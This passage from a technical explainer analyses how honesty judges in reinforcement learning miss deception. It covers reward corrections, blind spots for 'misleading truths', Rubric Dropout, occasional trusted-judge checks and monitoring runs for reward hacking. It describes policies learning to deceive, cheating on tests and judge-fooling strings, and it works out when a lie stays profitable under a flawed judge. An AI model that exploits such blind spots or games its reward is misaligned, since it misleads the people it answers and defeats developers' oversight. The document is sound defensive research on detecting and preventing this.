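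If the verdict is the whole reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, a developer can instead correct the training update for the judge's error rates. Cai and colleagues do this in two ways. Their backward correction replaces the verdict with

(verdict − (1 − *d*)) / *J*

For a judge with *d* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05, a passed answer gets a reward of 0.80/0.75, or 1.07, and a flagged one gets −0.27. The average reward is then exactly 1 for honest answers and exactly 0 for deceptive ones, as it would be with a perfect judge. But dividing by a small *J* magnifies every mistake. With the weak judge, the two rewards are 2.17 and −1.17.

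The forward correction multiplies each answer's update by a weight, which is *f* if the judge passes the answer and *f* − 1 if the judge flags it. The average weights are

- honest answer: (1 − *f*)*f* + *f*(*f* − 1) = 0
- deceptive answer: (1 − *d*)*f* + *d*(*f* − 1) = −*J*

On average, the update leaves honest answers alone and makes deceptive ones less probable, so the share of honest answers rises. The weights never exceed 1 in size, and the developer needs to know only the false-alarm rate, *f*. This rate is easier to estimate than the rate of missed deceptions because all the false alarms are among the flagged answers, and a trusted judge can recheck a sample of those. Missed deceptions are scattered among the many answers that the judge passed.

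Neither correction adds information about which answers are deceptive. The backward correction puts the raw verdict on a larger scale, and the forward weights differ by 1, just as the raw verdicts do. Egashira and colleagues say that Cai's correction effectively changes the learning rate.

Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel a simple change of scale. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide. An honesty penalty largely avoids the problem, because raising λ increases the penalty relative to the task gain, and dividing both by the same number doesn't change that ratio.

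### How much the corrections recover

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random during mathematics training. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in five of their settings.

| Model and test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *J* | No noise | Noise | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
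| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

*J* alone predicts the losses poorly. At the same *J* of 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27.4. The correction helped in every Dr. GRPO setting, but for the Qwen models it recovered only a fifth to just over half of the loss. In the top row, the corrected run scored higher than the run without noise, so part of that gain must come from something other than undoing the noise. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

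They then used real reward models and estimated the models' error rates from labeled examples. One, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Correcting for those rates raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in these tests. On programming problems the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The researchers made the wrong answers in their labeled set by altering correct ones, so the estimated rates may not hold for a policy's own mistakes.

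They also derive how many labels such an estimate needs. Their bound requires about 390 honest and 390 deceptive answers to estimate *J* to within 20% with 95% confidence if *J* is 0.75, and about 2,400 of each if it is 0.30.

Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on a rule-based checker that often rejected right answers. They estimated its false-alarm rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. The correction raised four models' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points. For three of the four, using the small model's judgments directly, without correcting the gradient, did worse than using the rule-based checker alone.

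### Errors that follow the answer's content

A correction based on average error rates treats all passed answers alike. If judge S passes a misleading truth, that answer gets the same corrected reward as an honest one and still keeps its task gain. No formula that uses only the verdict can separate the two.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when error rates vary with the answer, their formulas correct only the average. They tested one such case, in which the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3 to 17.6. The backward correction raised it to 31.2 and the forward correction to 31.9.

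This is only limited evidence that the corrections can handle systematic errors, because the verdicts favoured right answers in both groups of formats (*J* was 0.75 for one and 0.35 for the other). For misleading truths, judge S has a *J* of 0.05, far below the 0.30 needed for the penalty to outweigh the task gain. In Zhu and Kang's experiment with wrong answer keys, the errors favoured particular wrong answers, and knowing the true error rate did not help. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested either correction against missed errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

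Re-estimating the rates during training would help somewhat. As misleading truths became more common, the measured *J* of judge S would fall and the correction would raise λ. But a higher λ helps only if the judge flags misleading truths more often than honest answers.

### Repairing a blind spot

When a judge has a blind spot for one kind of deception, the developer can raise the judge's detection rate for that kind above the break-even rate, reduce the reward for that deception, or keep the policy closer to its starting model. The table shows how much each change would help with judge S if the rest of the worked example stayed the same.

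| Change | Final deception |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Detect 100% of fabrications instead of 95% | 26% |
| Double β to 0.2 | 13% |
| Cut the task gain of misleading truths from 0.3 to 0.05 | 3.7% |
| Detect 35% of misleading truths instead of 10% | 3.7% |
| Detect 80% of misleading truths instead of 10% | 1.0% |

Raising detection of misleading truths to 80% reduces final deception from 26% to 1%, although the judge's overall detection rate on the starting policy rises only from 80% to 85%. Perfect detection of fabrications would raise the overall rate almost as much, to 83%, but would not reduce final deception. Most of the benefit comes from reaching the break-even rate of 35%, so a developer doesn't need an excellent detector for every kind of deception.

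The repair must not make the judge more suspicious of everything. If it raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, break-even would be 60%, the same as the rate at which S catches omissions, and final deception would be 11%. It is safer to give the judge the evidence it lacks, such as the full work log, or to add a check for that one kind of deception.

Using a judge that is more accurate overall may not help much. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that was far more accurate than a common rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Targeted repairs look more promising. In Zhang's programming experiments, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

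Developers can reduce the task gain by rewarding honest reports of failure more, or by scoring the work itself instead of the policy's account of it. Too large a reward for admitting failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Another approach, which Gupta and Joshi also review, uses the policy's internal activations. Researchers found an activation pattern that accompanied cheating on programming tests, then reduced the training advantage of answers that showed it. The share of cheating answers fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, though the model still solved only 12.0% of the problems.

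Raising the KL coefficient β reduced deception in some of Cundy and Gleave's experiments, and it doesn't require knowing what the judge's blind spot is. But unless judge S is repaired, no value of β brings final deception below about 13%.

### When selection moves to another blind spot

Catching more misleading truths doesn't make any other kind of deception more profitable, because in the selection formula the odds of each kind relative to honesty depend only on that kind's own task gain and detection rate. After the repair, judge S's largest remaining blind spot is omissions, which it detects 60% of the time. This is well above break-even, so omissions end at 0.9% of answers.

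The objection does hold if the policy can reach another kind of deception that is below break-even. Suppose S also missed 90% of a fourth kind, which made up 0.1% of answers at the start. This kind would grow to 1.7% of answers if the developer repaired the blind spot for misleading truths, and to 1.3% without the repair. With β at 0.05, it would reach 17% after the repair, and the developer would have to repair the blind spot for the fourth kind too.

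In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi that fits this account, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong mathematics answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Averaged over ten runs, the number of wrong answers the judge accepted during training fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. But a wrong answer that passes 31% of the time earns much less on average than a right one, which may be why the policy did not exploit these blind spots.

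Real policies may not follow the formula exactly. A policy that has already learned to mislead might find a similar wording more easily than one starting afresh. A judge with an 80% detection rate may also never catch some wordings. A developer should therefore test a repaired judge on examples of the same kind that were not used for the repair.

### Occasional verdicts from a trusted judge

A developer who doesn't know where the blind spots are can let a trusted judge replace the honesty judge at some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their faulty arithmetic checkers. In the plateau cases, using a correct checker at one step in ten brought the policy close to normal performance, after a delay. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a correct checker at every second step.

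In most cases the policy kept using the rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the correct checker.

A lie that brings a task gain is harder to neutralise, because the policy can't combine it with honesty in the same way. If a perfect trusted judge replaced S at one step in ten, the average detection rate for misleading truths would rise only to 19%, and final deception would fall from 26% to about 12%. Misleading truths would stop increasing relative to honesty if the trusted judge handled about 26% of steps. If it handled every second step, final deception would be 0.4%.

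The developer could also subtract more for a lie that the trusted judge catches. If the trusted judge gives verdicts at one step in ten, misleading truths would break even in this example with a penalty of about 2.6 at those steps. A large penalty does little harm to honest answers if the trusted judge raises few false alarms. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo part of the increase, and no one seems to have tried a larger penalty of this kind.

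Which problems get trusted verdicts may matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of policies trained to agree with their own most common answer. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

### Making a judge's preferences harder to learn

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judge unchanged and varies which criteria count toward the reward. The judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. At every training step, the method randomly ignores some of the criteria. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and it needs no extra judge calls.

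The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers on benchmarks separate from the training questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is too expensive to use at every step. The researchers tracked the scores it gave, the gap between the two judges' scores, and overclaiming, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected.

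Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The next table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for the two 8-billion-parameter policies.

| | Stronger judge's score | Gap between judges | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 40.4% |
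| Medical, about half dropped | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 37.2% |
| Science, no dropout | 50.4% | 37.2 points | 37.3% |
| Science, about half dropped | 57.4% | 29.5 points | 29.5% |

Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. At 60%, the medical score was slightly worse than without dropout. For the smallest medical policy, dropping about half did not raise the stronger judge's score, and the gap between judges grew. Each condition was run only once.

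Dropout mainly slowed the decline and barely changed the best score of each run. Without dropout, the medical policy peaked at 31.2%, higher than the 30.1% that the dropout policy averaged later. On science questions, the policy without dropout peaked at 67.5%, while the dropout policy later averaged 57.4%. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut when another is dropped. If three criteria express the same requirement and the dropout rate is 50%, independent dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so it would remove that requirement half the time. Block Dropout improved the stronger judge's score further in both subjects and at every model size.

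On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours. Yang and colleagues show that it adds noise and rescales the expected advantage, and that GRPO's normalisation then removes the rescaling. The noise is largest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, so the policy should learn such shortcuts more slowly. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

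If an honesty judge has several separate checks, using a random selection of them each time (dropout) might delay a model in learning to exploit a fault in one of them. It wouldn't help if all the checks missed the same kind of deception, since every selection would miss it too.

### What to watch during a run

The most direct measure is how often each kind of deception appears in the policy's current answers, together with how often the honesty judge detects it. To measure both, a trusted judge has to read a sample that includes answers the honesty judge passed, because those include the missed deceptions. By the end of training, about a quarter of the passed answers are deceptive under S, compared with about one in a thousand under R. Even a small sample would be enough to tell S from R, if the trusted judge can recognise misleading truths.

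The gap between the two judges' totals takes less work to track because it doesn't require a list of kinds. Compared with a perfect trusted judge, S's flag rate is 2.5 points too low on the starting policy and about 20 points too low after training. Yang and colleagues track changes in the gap rather than its size, because a judge that is always too harsh or too lenient shifts its scores by a constant. They also acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change with the policy.

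A developer should set a stopping rule before training starts, because an early fall in total deception, as under S, makes it tempting to continue. Suppose the trusted judge reads 200 new answers at each check, and training stops if ten or more are misleading truths. While misleading truths still make up 2% of answers, each check has about a 0.7% chance of stopping training needlessly. Once they reach 8%, around when total deception is lowest, the chance of stopping is 96%. The developer can then return to an earlier version of the policy and repair the judge before continuing.

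A rule can also combine two signals. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the reward gap and the frequency of the rewarded feature to estimate the step at which exploitation starts. For self-praise on instruction tasks, every threshold the researchers tried put the start between steps 478 and 492. For the rigid format, which spread slowly, the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so someone who chose the threshold during the run could have justified 142 more steps of training.

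The same researchers built a language-model agent to search training logs for exploitation. It saw the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed which feature the policy was exploiting, measured how common that feature was, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

The best version found exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, and its dates were off by 120 steps in total. The rigid format accounted for 82 of those steps, but the agent's date in that case was still within the range that different thresholds gave. General coding agents also detected all six cases but were off by 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each training step in isolation, missed three of the six.

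Because the agent compared early answers with late ones, its accuracy doesn't show how soon it would raise an alarm during a run. The comparison also covered only runs with exploitation, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Each run had one planted feature visible in the text, such as praise or a fixed format. An omission may leave no such trace, and an agent without the underlying facts could easily overlook it.
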